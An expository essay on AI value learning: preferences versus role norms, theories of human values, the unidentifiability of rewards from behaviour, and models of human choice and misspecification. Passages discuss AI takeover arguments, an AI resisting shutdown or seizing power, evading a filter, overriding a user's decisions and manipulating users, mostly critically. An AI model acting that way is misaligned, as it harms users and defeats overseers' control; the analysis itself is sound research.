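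Reasons also help a system predict what people want in situations it has never observed. The example in de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is a scorpion in the bedroom. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure the cousin doesn't want one there, because it would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health. He expresses this as a formula:

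$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

The value V of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r, plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things she cares about, x₁ to xₙ. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and puts her risk at 10% without a vaccine and 4% with it. Vaccination cuts her expected loss from 10 to 4, so it is worth 6 to her, although it has no intrinsic value. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

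A system that only sees Miriam get the injection may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding. It would then recommend the vaccine even if she were immune, and it would miss her interest in other ways of avoiding flu. De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are far more predictable than researchers tend to assume. The formula lets a system work out what people value as a means, but someone still has to find out each person's basic values and beliefs. He also leaves open what a system should do for a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking is almost harmless.

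Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' second complaint is that some values have no common scale. They describe someone who can stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say which is better, but that doesn't mean the options are equally good. Philosophers test for the difference by adding, say, £10 a month to the second option. If the two had been exactly equal, the second would now be better, but most people who were undecided before will still be undecided. No pair of numbers can represent this, because one number is always larger than, smaller than or equal to another.

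The standard reply is that a person with such gaps in her preferences can be exploited. Call the free country A, the secure country B, and the secure country with the extra £10 a month B+. She swaps B+ for A, since she prefers neither, and then A for B for the same reason. She is now £10 a month worse off, although she never accepted anything she considered worse than what she had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can follow a rule from recent decision theory and never accept an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down B+ when she took A, so she refuses B and avoids the loss. The exploitation argument therefore doesn't show that a rational agent must rank everything.

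De Font-Reaulx, by contrast, gives every outcome a single number, and cites neuroscience according to which the brain calculates in a common currency of subjective value. The two positions are less opposed than they look. Someone who has to choose a country will choose one, and something in her brain will determine her choice, but that doesn't show that she judges the chosen country to be better.

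Adding up rewards moment by moment can also miss how an action relates to earlier events. If Ruth spends Thursday with her sister, she may be keeping a promise she made on Monday or just having dinner. A reward function based only on Thursday assigns both cases the same reward unless the designer includes the promise in the description of Thursday.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately on each value that matters to her, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then acts. For Ruth's week, the first stage might produce one ranking by work done, another by rest and a third by time with family. In the second stage, she might decide that family comes first this week, or that she needs at least one free evening and otherwise wants to finish as much as possible. If she can't decide, the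 model leaves the gap open, and the planner can detect that it should ask her. The earlier assumption that a free Thursday is worth three finished items leaves out the first two stages. It may be accurate for one week, but it doesn't explain why Ruth would make that trade or show whether she would make it the week after.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no good reason to align AI with preferences if preferences are incomplete, change over time and depend on other people. They suggest aligning a system with the norms of its role instead, so a general assistant should meet the standards for a good assistant, much as people expect certain things of a good doctor whatever the patient asks for.

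They sketch what these standards might include. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one situation holds in another. When a choice is hard because the options are so different, it helps the person understand them and leaves the decision to her. It gives her values priority over a passing request, lets those values change, and doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, so it may try to talk an angry user out of harming someone and may refuse to help with the harm. The people affected would have to agree on the standards, and different systems could have different ones.

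This is close to existing practice. RLHF trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, and those people usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they would like for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers who describe this as learning human preferences are teaching the model a role.

Norms also address manipulation, which a richer reward function might make worse. A designer could give the planner a separate reward function for each kind of request. If the planner adds up rewards across all of them, it gains by steering Ruth towards requests that are easy to satisfy, for example by persuading her to cancel the trip to see her sister. A norm against manipulation forbids this, provided the planner can recognise manipulation.

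That proviso limits what the proposal can do, because a planner can't follow the standards for a good assistant without much of the psychology that preferences were supposed to make unnecessary. The standards refer to Ruth's values, to legitimate changes in them and to choices that are hard for her. The proposal mainly changes how the planner uses its information about her psychology. For example, if Ruth were tired, the planner would wait until morning to ask her to approve the timetable.

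### Preferences as a working tool

The best argument for preferences is practical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single number works well enough in narrow tasks without serious dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Most of Ruth's week consists of choices like these, such as whether to go to the dentist on Tuesday or Wednesday, which she can make without a theory of family life.

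Thin concepts are also easier to learn. Suppose someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. Under a simple model, her purchases suggest that she likes apples more. A model that can represent any preference over whole sequences of events also allows the explanation that she wanted exactly ten apples followed by two oranges. This explanation fits her purchases equally well but predicts nothing about what she will buy next. A richer description of a person needs more data or more assumptions, and some of those assumptions will be wrong.

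Relying on preferences also gives the user some protection from the designer. A planner built on a theory of what is good for Ruth can overrule her whenever her choices conflict with the theory, but a planner that treats her choices as evidence has to take her objections into account, even when it can't explain them. This protection matters more if the theory draws on unsettled psychology, such as some of the work on emotion and moral judgment.

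A designer can use this method without believing that values consist only of preferences. They can collect rankings, allow the answer "I can't say", and ask for reasons when a choice is unusual or has large consequences. The method becomes unsafe when one system advises the same person for years in every part of her life, because the system then influences the preferences by which it measures its success. More data about those preferences can't show whether she has learned something or given in to the system's influence.

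### Where values come from

A designer who wants to model more than people's preferences can ask what produces their values. Explanations differ in how much they attribute to innate drives, culture and conflict within the mind.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes starts from innate drives. On his account, most of the brain learns from experience, while older structures, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply its signals of what is good and bad. Some of these signals are social, such as distress at a friend's suffering and pleasure at being admired. A child learns from her culture what counts as admirable, but without the drives she wouldn't care. A designer who accepts this has to work out how the drives function and build a counterpart into the AI's reward system, but nobody understands the relevant brain circuits well enough to turn them into a program. People with strong psychopathic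 traits often know moral rules well but don't care about them, which supports the theory. It would count against the theory if people who lacked the drives regularly became caring through upbringing alone.

An account that starts from language and culture gives innate drives a smaller role. Hunger and pain direct behaviour when they are strong, but comfortable people spend most of their time on things that neither settles. They then rely on ideas about what a person should do, absorbed from parents, friends and books. Through repetition, words such as "fair" and "loyal" become linked with each other and with praise or blame, and people start to pursue fairness and loyalty for their own sake. This could explain why people who agree on one political question so often agree on others that are logically unrelated. A designer following this account would train a system on human writing so that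 it acquires the same concepts, and then reward it for acting on the right ones. Systems that understand fairness in great detail but stop acting on it in unfamiliar situations would be evidence against the account. Toddlers help strangers before they can discuss fairness, which is already a problem for any version that gives innate drives almost no role.

Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) describes a mind made of several parts. Each part tracks something, such as hunger or social status, predicts what its level should be, and pushes for action when reality differs. The person's actions result from a negotiation between the parts. In this model, goals are hard to separate from beliefs. Someone who firmly expects to fail may act in ways that cause the failure, and a system that infers goals from actions would conclude that she wanted to fail.

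The model also complicates the obvious remedy of asking Ruth what she wants. One part of her answers when the planner asks about her career, and another answers when it asks about her sister. A planner that chooses its questions can therefore influence the result without lying. Kulveit recommends research on inferring the motives of interacting parts, and on learning from groups, because much of what one person wants depends on what she imagines the others want. He also suggests that aligning AI with people would be safer if they resolved their inner conflicts first.

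Kulveit's theory would look weaker if people traded very different goods as consistently as they trade shares, but he thinks they don't. Ruth, for example, might refuse £60 to give up an evening, then spend the whole of the next one driving across town to save £10. A reader of the essay pointed out that the idea of a mind with several parts doesn't depend on this particular theory of the brain, which makes the idea more robust. The reader also argued that serving a collection of agents isn't too hard if one can find a fair division between them, but that works only if someone can identify the parts and say what fairness between them means. Kulveit says he has no formal training in neuroscience and trusts his research questions more than the details of the model.

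The three accounts could all be partly true, since innate drives might motivate people to act on ideas that they learn from their culture and that then conflict. The accounts disagree about what a system trained only on text would lack. Byrnes would expect it to understand kindness without being kind. On the cultural account, it would have most of what it needs, but its concepts would still have to be connected to its actions. Kulveit worries that it might learn mainly from the part of the mind that explains and justifies itself to others, which may not represent the rest.

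### Whether safe motives have to resemble human ones

A designer may not have to reproduce human motives. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that machine learning produces AIs with strange, inhuman drives, and that a powerful enough one would be fatal to humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He finds it plausible that current methods produce somewhat alien motives, and he accepts that hardly anything of value to people might remain if a superintelligence shaped the entire future around a slightly wrong long-term goal. But he thinks designers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and rejects *rogue* options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

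Carlsmith thinks this leaves more room for error, because the motive works as a filter on actions. An honest person in his sense refuses to tell a lie now, even if her refusal will lead her to tell five later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. He compares her with a program that recognises cats, which can be right about nearly every photograph even if its concept of a cat differs from ours. The difference would probably matter much more if the program had to create the most catlike image possible, because it would be pushing the concept to an extreme.

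He then imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which leads to the same behaviour in training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The second AI is still safe if it never encounters a dangerous situation where schmonesty and honesty differ. Ruth's planner might count leaving out the reason for cancelling a lunch as a lie, which would be odd but harmless. If it didn't count false calendar entries as lies, the mismatch would affect the cases where she needs it to be honest.

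Two main difficulties would remain, Carlsmith says, even if the AI understood honesty as people do. An AI with a strong goal may look for a way around the filter and take power without technically lying. The motive must also have the right strength, because the AI will give in when the stakes are high if it is too weak, and will be too cautious to be useful if it is too strong. Alien motives add a third difficulty, since they make the AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people. He is hopeful partly because the chatbots of the time followed instructions well in unfamiliar situations, but few of those situations gave a chatbot a real chance to seize power.

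Human motives may not be a safe model to copy either. Human kindness developed among people of roughly equal strength, who could hit back, gossip or leave. Courts and concern for reputation still help keep people kind. Nobody knows how kind a person would remain if no one could ever stop her, and absolute rulers have often been cruel. Carlsmith points out that the classic argument for AI risk also applies to an AI with perfect human values, since power is useful for good ends too. The argument would still apply if the AI had human virtues as well, because it could look for a virtuous way to take over.

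Resembling people is not enough to make a system safe, and Carlsmith gives good reasons to doubt that it is necessary. Resemblance would make a system easier to predict, because people have long practice in predicting each other. But even a system with quite alien motives needs to understand people to reject lies, because whether a sentence deceives someone depends on what they already believe and how they will interpret it.

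A system can learn many such facts about people from observation and text, but not which of those facts should guide it, because a record of what people do doesn't establish what the system should aim for. The designer has to decide that, preferably after asking the people affected.

| Kind of knowledge | What the designer must supply | What a system might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion and motivation | Whether to serve what people seek out, what they enjoy or what they value on reflection | What Ruth seeks out and enjoys, and how tiredness affects her choices |
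| Moral judgment | Which actions the system must refuse, and how much weight each refusal has | How people apply words such as "honest" to new cases |
| Social understanding and norms | The standards for the system's own role | What Ruth's colleagues expect, and which invitations she accepts out of politeness |
| Development and change of values | Which ways of influencing a user's values are acceptable | That Ruth's tastes have changed, and sometimes why |
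| Differences between persons and cultures | Whose judgments count, and what to do when they conflict | Local customs and individual habits |

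## Separating what people value from the mistakes they make

A system that learns about someone from her behaviour has only her actions as evidence, and people often do things they don't want to do. Whether Ruth's planner should book next week's gym sessions depends on whether she has been skipping them out of dislike or tiredness. Armstrong and the machine learning researcher Sören Mindermann proved that no amount of observation can settle such questions unless somebody makes an assumption that doesn't come from the observations.

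### Cake every day

Suppose a canteen offers Ruth cake or fruit every day, and she always takes the cake. To explain this policy, researchers divide her into two parts. Her reward function says how much she wants each thing. Her *planner* is the process, rational or not, that turns those wants into actions, so it includes her skills, habits and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with her behaviour if together they produce it. At least three pairs are:

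| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What Ruth takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Perverse: picks the lowest reward | 0 | 1 | Cake |
| Habit: picks cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Cake |

All three pairs predict the same lunch tomorrow, but an assistant that orders for Ruth needs to know which is right. It should order cake if she is rational and fruit if she is perverse. If she is a creature of habit, it can order whatever is cheaper.

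Changing the menu doesn't help, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit any new observation. If the canteen adds soup and Ruth takes it, a rational Ruth likes soup even more than cake, a perverse Ruth dislikes soup even more than cake, and the habit is now "soup if there is any, otherwise cake".

*Inverse reinforcement learning*, the usual technical name for reward inference, has older and milder ambiguities too. Doubling all of Ruth's rewards changes none of her choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes another ambiguity that remains even when the designer knows the planner. A reward function could give Ruth five extra points for entering the gym and take them back when she leaves, without changing her behavior. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that two reward functions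 that differ only in this way rank all policies in the same order, so this ambiguity does little harm. The rational and perverse pairs, by contrast, differ on which lunch is better for her.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer that knows how the environment works and what a person would do in every possible situation. Even this observer can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply output the policy. Researchers call this a *no-free-lunch* result, meaning that nothing can be learned without some assumption about the problem.

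An assistant that guesses wrong about what a person wants can serve that person very badly. *Regret* is the gap between what the assistant achieves and the best it could have achieved, measured by what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that every strategy has at least half the maximum regret for some reward function. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1. If the assistant orders cake and Ruth's true rewards are −1 for cake and 1 for fruit, it loses 2 points, the most it can lose. If it instead tosses a coin every day to choose between them, it loses an average of 1 point in the worst case, and no other strategy does better.

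When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule lets them avoid most no-free-lunch results, and it might help here too if the sensible pair is simple and the absurd ones are complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this is the case using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, which Legg and Hutter also used to weight environments.

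Their proof starts from whichever compatible pair has the shortest program. Applying its planner to its reward function yields the person's complete policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into any of three *degenerate* pairs, which reproduce all her behaviour without separating wants from mistakes:

- A planner that always outputs the policy, with a reward of zero for everything.
- A greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.
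- The same greedy planner and reward function with their signs reversed.

Each degenerate pair is therefore only a few lines longer than the simplest pair that fits, so Occam's razor gives hardly any reason to reject it. The greedy pair looked sensible at lunch, where it implied that Ruth likes cake, but applied to her whole life it implies that she wanted to miss her train, mistype her password and pay for a gym she doesn't visit.

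Knowing the right pair would not solve the problem either. Suppose a researcher has it and reverses the reward function, so that everything Ruth wants counts as bad. The researcher also reverses the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it gets. The two changes cancel out and add little more than two minus signs to the program. A system that chose this version would predict Ruth perfectly while working towards what she wants least. In the usual form of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability. If the reversal adds three bits, the reversed version is an eighth as probable as the right one, so its probability is one in nine if there are no other candidates.

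Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the habit pair, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. It doesn't exclude the greedy pairs either, if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the planner's complexity, or only the reward function's, fails because in each degenerate pair, one of the two is already as simple as possible.

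A contrived programming language could change the result, as it could for universal intelligence. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages in which a short program can express operations such as "apply this planner to this reward function". Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

### The unproved step

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, partly because it has to contain a lot of detail about mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to include how strong this effect is in each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains the prices people would pay, but not the judgment that part of each price is a mistake.

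People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and scientists have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

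The reasonable pair could still be the shortest program for a person's behaviour. If Ruth's brain really has wants and plans how to satisfy them, the shortest description of what she does may well include those wants. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would contain the reasonable pair plus a few extra lines. A search that started with the shortest programs would therefore find the reasonable pair first.

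Armstrong replies that the reasonable pair can generate more than behaviour, because it also determines how far each choice falls short of what the person wants. He compares two compressed files, one that unpacks into a picture and one that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one. The file with two pictures has to be larger unless some short rule derives the second picture from the first. Nobody has found such a rule for deriving mistakes from behaviour, but nobody has had a complete record of anyone's behaviour to search. The objection is therefore still open, though it wouldn't help a designer much even if it were right, because the reversed pair would still be only a few bits longer.

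Physicists could also insert two cancelling minus signs into their laws without changing any prediction, which does no harm because physicists mainly want the predictions. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a similar contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described how people treat things as having beliefs and desires to predict their behaviour. A designer attributes preferences to Ruth to satisfy them, and two explanations that predict the same behaviour can require opposite actions.

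### What people assume about each other

The theorem doesn't show that people have no preferences, or that nobody can know them. Anyone who sees Ruth running after a bus knows that she wants to catch it. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*. Such an assumption says which parts of behaviour express values and which are mistakes, and different ones pick different explanations of Ruth's lunch:

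- **People are fairly good at getting what they want.** This excludes the perverse planner and makes a habit that ignores her wants unlikely, so Ruth likes cake.
- **Regret is a sign of a mistake.** If Ruth wishes every evening that she had eaten fruit, then she prefers fruit, as in the perverse pair. A more believable planner would be one that gives in to temptation.
- **An action that stays the same when its results get worse is a habit.** If the canteen switches to dry, tasteless cake and Ruth still takes it, the habit pair is right. Without the assumption, her choice shows nothing, because she might like dry cake.

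These assumptions can conflict. Ruth may generally be good at getting what she wants, but choose cake every day and regret it every evening. The designer can't tell from her behaviour whether her choice or her regret should count for more, and so has to decide.

Some assumptions about human error are more useful to a machine than others. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, a common error known as the planning fallacy. A system that mistook this for a love of short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so the student could write it again.

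Shah and colleagues wanted a system to learn such errors. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this isn't enough, because someone who pursues what she wants behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always acts against her wants. So they added one of two assumptions, either that the person is close to rational or that the system is told what she wants in some of the tasks. If the system is told that Ruth wants to catch her flights, and she reliably catches them, it can infer that she doesn't act against her wants and use this to work out what she wants at lunch.

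Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated agents moving around a grid. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. A neural network that learned how the agents planned could infer their rewards better than a method that assumed the wrong bias. But the network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it. They recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

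Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, leave out the planner. They train a network to predict reward functions directly from behaviour, using many examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward function. The network came close to the best possible score on a test that Shah and colleagues designed. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very bad demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

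This doesn't contradict the theorem, because somebody supplied the correct rewards for the training examples. That is easy when an experimenter tells people to put a block on a shelf. It is much harder for a decision such as whether Ruth should move abroad, because whoever writes down the "correct" reward has to decide what she values, and so makes the normative assumption. The method also requires people to behave the same way in training and in use, so data about blocks and shelves would be little help with decisions about moving abroad.

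### Doing better than imitation

In 2015, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without using program lengths. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The system only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open.

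A system that only had to do as well as Ruth wouldn't need to solve this problem, because it could copy her. The more accurately it predicted her, the better the copy would be, and a perfect copy would make all her double bookings too. To do better than Ruth, the system has to know which parts of her behaviour to change. A model of her errors lets the system remove the double bookings and keep the free Thursday, even though both appear regularly in her calendar. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

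Ordinary machine learning doesn't produce such a model, because it rewards accurate prediction, and a system can predict a double booking without classifying it as a mistake. Most methods of reward inference instead assume that people choose well, apart from random noise. Christiano objects that human decisions come from a complicated mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone wants an assistant to maximise. He thinks cognitive science is more likely to show that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

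Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is good enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites successes in predicting trajectories and guiding self-driving cars in new surroundings, though it calls the general problem ill-posed. Christiano doubts that the method can extend to designing a city or running a company.

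His argument applies only to systems that have to get their goals from human behaviour. Even Ruth's planner only has to classify the habits it proposes to change. It could ask her about those, but her answers are behaviour too, and the imagined table already contains them. If she says yes to a timetable late at night, the planner needs a way to tell whether she meant it or just wanted to go to bed.

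### Building preferences from mental models

Armstrong proposes using something other than behaviour. He and Mindermann give the example of a poker hand in which Alice has very good cards. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. If she wants his money, she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls because they are above half. If she wants to seduce him by letting him win, she concludes from his confidence that he has the unlikely hand, and calls because she puts her chances below half. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand and lead to the same action, but her reasoning would reveal which she has.

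An observer who could see that reasoning would still have to know which process in Alice's brain represents her chance of winning. In philosophy, the *symbol grounding* problem is the question of how internal symbols get their meaning.

Armstrong developed the idea into a research programme in 2019. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inference, but people must give it the right assumptions. The basic unit is a *partial preference*, a comparison someone makes in her mental model of a situation while keeping everything else the same, such as "I'd rather be rich than poor". Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption.

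The system would find partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, because long ones might create the preferences they were supposed to reveal. It would weight each preference by its strength, extend it to other situations and add the results together to form a single utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world. *Meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's own preferences, would adjust the weights.

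Suppose Ruth's preference for the taste of cake has a weight of 3, and her preference for healthier fruit has a weight of 2. Cake wins, but she also wishes she cared less about sweet things. If this wish halves the weight of taste to 1.5, fruit wins. The procedure should also correct factual errors. If Ruth eats cake only because she wrongly believes it keeps her alert, the system should record a wish to be alert, not a wish for cake. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory preferences.

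The most practical objection is that nobody can yet read such comparisons from a brain. A system would have to rely largely on what people say. Speech is behaviour, so the system would need further assumptions about when people describe their thoughts correctly. Armstrong expects any real version to be a rough approximation, but he argues that even this would avoid the worst outcomes, since a system that accounted for people's hatred of total loneliness wouldn't isolate everyone to spare them painful relationships. This is plausible only if the system has identified the main preferences correctly.

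It is also unclear how to extend a partial preference to unfamiliar situations. For example, someone may value conscious happiness without knowing which physical systems are conscious. Armstrong agrees that standard machine learning can't answer that. He puts everything into one utility function because he expects such functions to stay stable when an AI modifies itself. This approach is open to the objection by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that some values have no common scale.

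The result would also be hard to check, because Armstrong thinks people construct the utility function rather than discover it, so there is no true set of preferences to compare it with. Different reasonable ways of combining Ruth's partial preferences could produce different functions, and he can only hope that the differences are small.

Ruth might also reject a machine's account of what she really wants because a machine produced it. Armstrong suggests involving people in constructing the function, and says that if it seemed safe enough, its designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. Such manipulation would give Ruth a good reason to distrust the system, and her acceptance would no longer be evidence that the function was right.

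### The least a designer has to know

A designer who infers values from behaviour must assume something about how wants lead to actions. The assumption that people usually pursue what they want is easy to state and rules out the perverse planner, but it doesn't identify particular mistakes. This assumption may be enough for an assistant that repeats Ruth's ordinary choices. *Ultra-simplified research agenda* argues that inferring what people want in general requires a human theory of mind, which people use by instinct but find very hard to spell out.

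The designer needs more psychology if the planner will correct Ruth's mistakes, but only about those mistakes. To decide whether to book the gym, the planner needs a model of how tiredness affects her choices and a way to recognise when she is tired, but not a theory of how she learns languages. It also needs a rule for whether a decision she makes when tired counts as her own, and psychological findings can't supply that rule.

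Even the right planner and reward function would not make the assistant safe. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person isn't fully rational, an AI that maximises her reward function can achieve more reward by overriding her decisions, because it can pursue what she wants more effectively than she does. They note that their model doesn't yet capture self-determination. The designer therefore also has to know that people often care about making their own decisions, even bad ones, and decide when the assistant may overrule Ruth.

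## Choosing a model of human choice and measuring the cost of its errors

A planner needs a rule that connects what Ruth does to what she wants, which researchers call a *behavioural model*. The planner uses it to find the wants that best explain her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that the designer must supply at least part of this model. Any model simple enough to write down will be wrong about real people in some way, which researchers call *misspecification*. Some of these errors hardly matter, but others make the planner pursue the opposite of what Ruth wants.

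### How each model reads a choice

The simplest model, perfect rationality, assumes that Ruth always takes the action that brings her the most reward in the long run. If she takes cake, nothing else on the counter is worth more to her. If she takes cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday, then under this model neither choice can be a mistake, so she must value the two exactly equally.

*Boltzmann rationality* allows for slips by assuming that people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability that Ruth takes action *a* is

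$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

where Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes *a* now and chooses well afterwards, and the sum runs over all the actions *b* open to her. The rationality parameter β says how reliably her choices follow reward. If cake is worth 2 points to her, fruit 1 and soup 0, the formula gives these probabilities:

| β | Cake | Fruit | Soup |
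|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |

With two options, the probability of taking the better one is 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference in reward. Suppose Ruth chooses between cake and fruit and takes cake on 73 days out of 100. Then β times the gap is about 1. If β is 1, cake is worth 1 point more to her than fruit. If β is 0.5, it is worth 2 points more. Her choices are consistent with both, so a designer who picks the wrong β will get the size of the gap wrong but still conclude that she prefers cake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call this two-option formula the binary logit model, and that it is also the standard formula for training language models on people's comparisons.

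Other models describe a particular bias, and the best-known example concerns delay. Suppose Ruth takes £10 today over £15 tomorrow, but prefers £15 in 31 days to £10 in 30 days. Most models of reward inference assume that each day of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a fixed factor, d. Her first choice requires 15d to be less than 10, so d must be below 2/3. Her second choice also compares rewards one day apart but requires d to be above 2/3, so no fixed factor fits both choices.

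*Hyperbolic discounting* does fit them. In its simplest form, it divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay in days:

| Choice | Value of £10 | Value of £15 |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |
| In 30 or 31 days | 10/31 = 0.32 | 15/32 = 0.47 |

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the same pattern with money, where people will pay more to avoid a delay from today to tomorrow than to avoid a one-day delay a year from now. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites extensive research in behavioural science suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a fixed discount rate. Hyperbolic discounting could also explain why Ruth books Friday's gym session on Sunday and then skips it. The model predicts both decisions but doesn't determine which one the planner should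 respect.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built such biases into a program that infers preferences. They distinguished *naive* people, who don't foresee that they will change their minds, from *sophisticated* people, who do. Suppose Ruth wants to stop eating cake, and the short way home passes a bakery. If she is naive, she takes the short way, intending to walk past the bakery, but goes in; if she is sophisticated, she takes a longer route. Under a Boltzmann model with a fixed discount rate, the detour looks like a mistake or a fondness for walking. Evans et al. showed that a time-inconsistent person may visit one restaurant more often than another she likes better, and that their program can still infer which she prefers.

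### Small errors with large effects

A designer can't remove every error from a model of human choice, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred wants. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the setting of a dial. For any set of observations and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model, but whose wants the system gets so wrong that the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

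In a rough version of the construction, a system infers from a thermostat setting how warm Ruth likes her flat. People behave as the system's model predicts, except that those who love the cold are far more likely than it assumes to choose a setting in a tiny range around 21.3704 degrees. The range is so narrow that even they rarely choose it, so the real and assumed probabilities hardly differ overall. If Ruth's setting falls in that range, she almost certainly loves the cold, but the system concludes that she likes 21 degrees. Hong and her co-authors consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's oddity has to coincide with the actions the system happened to observe.

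Their encouraging result limits the average error:

$$\text{expected reward error}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{model error}$$

The reward error is again a squared distance. The model error is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person actually encounters. The number c measures how sharply behaviour singles out one reward function. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.1, the expected reward error is at most 0.4, and halving the model error halves this limit.

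The guarantee requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best.

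An error that grows in proportion can still be large. For someone who is more short-sighted than the model assumes, they show that the model error is at most

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where |A| is the number of actions, R<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward, and the two γs are the assumed and the real discount factors. With five actions, rewards of up to 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a real one of 0.8, the limit is 50. Two policies that far apart have almost nothing in common, so in this case the formula guarantees very little.

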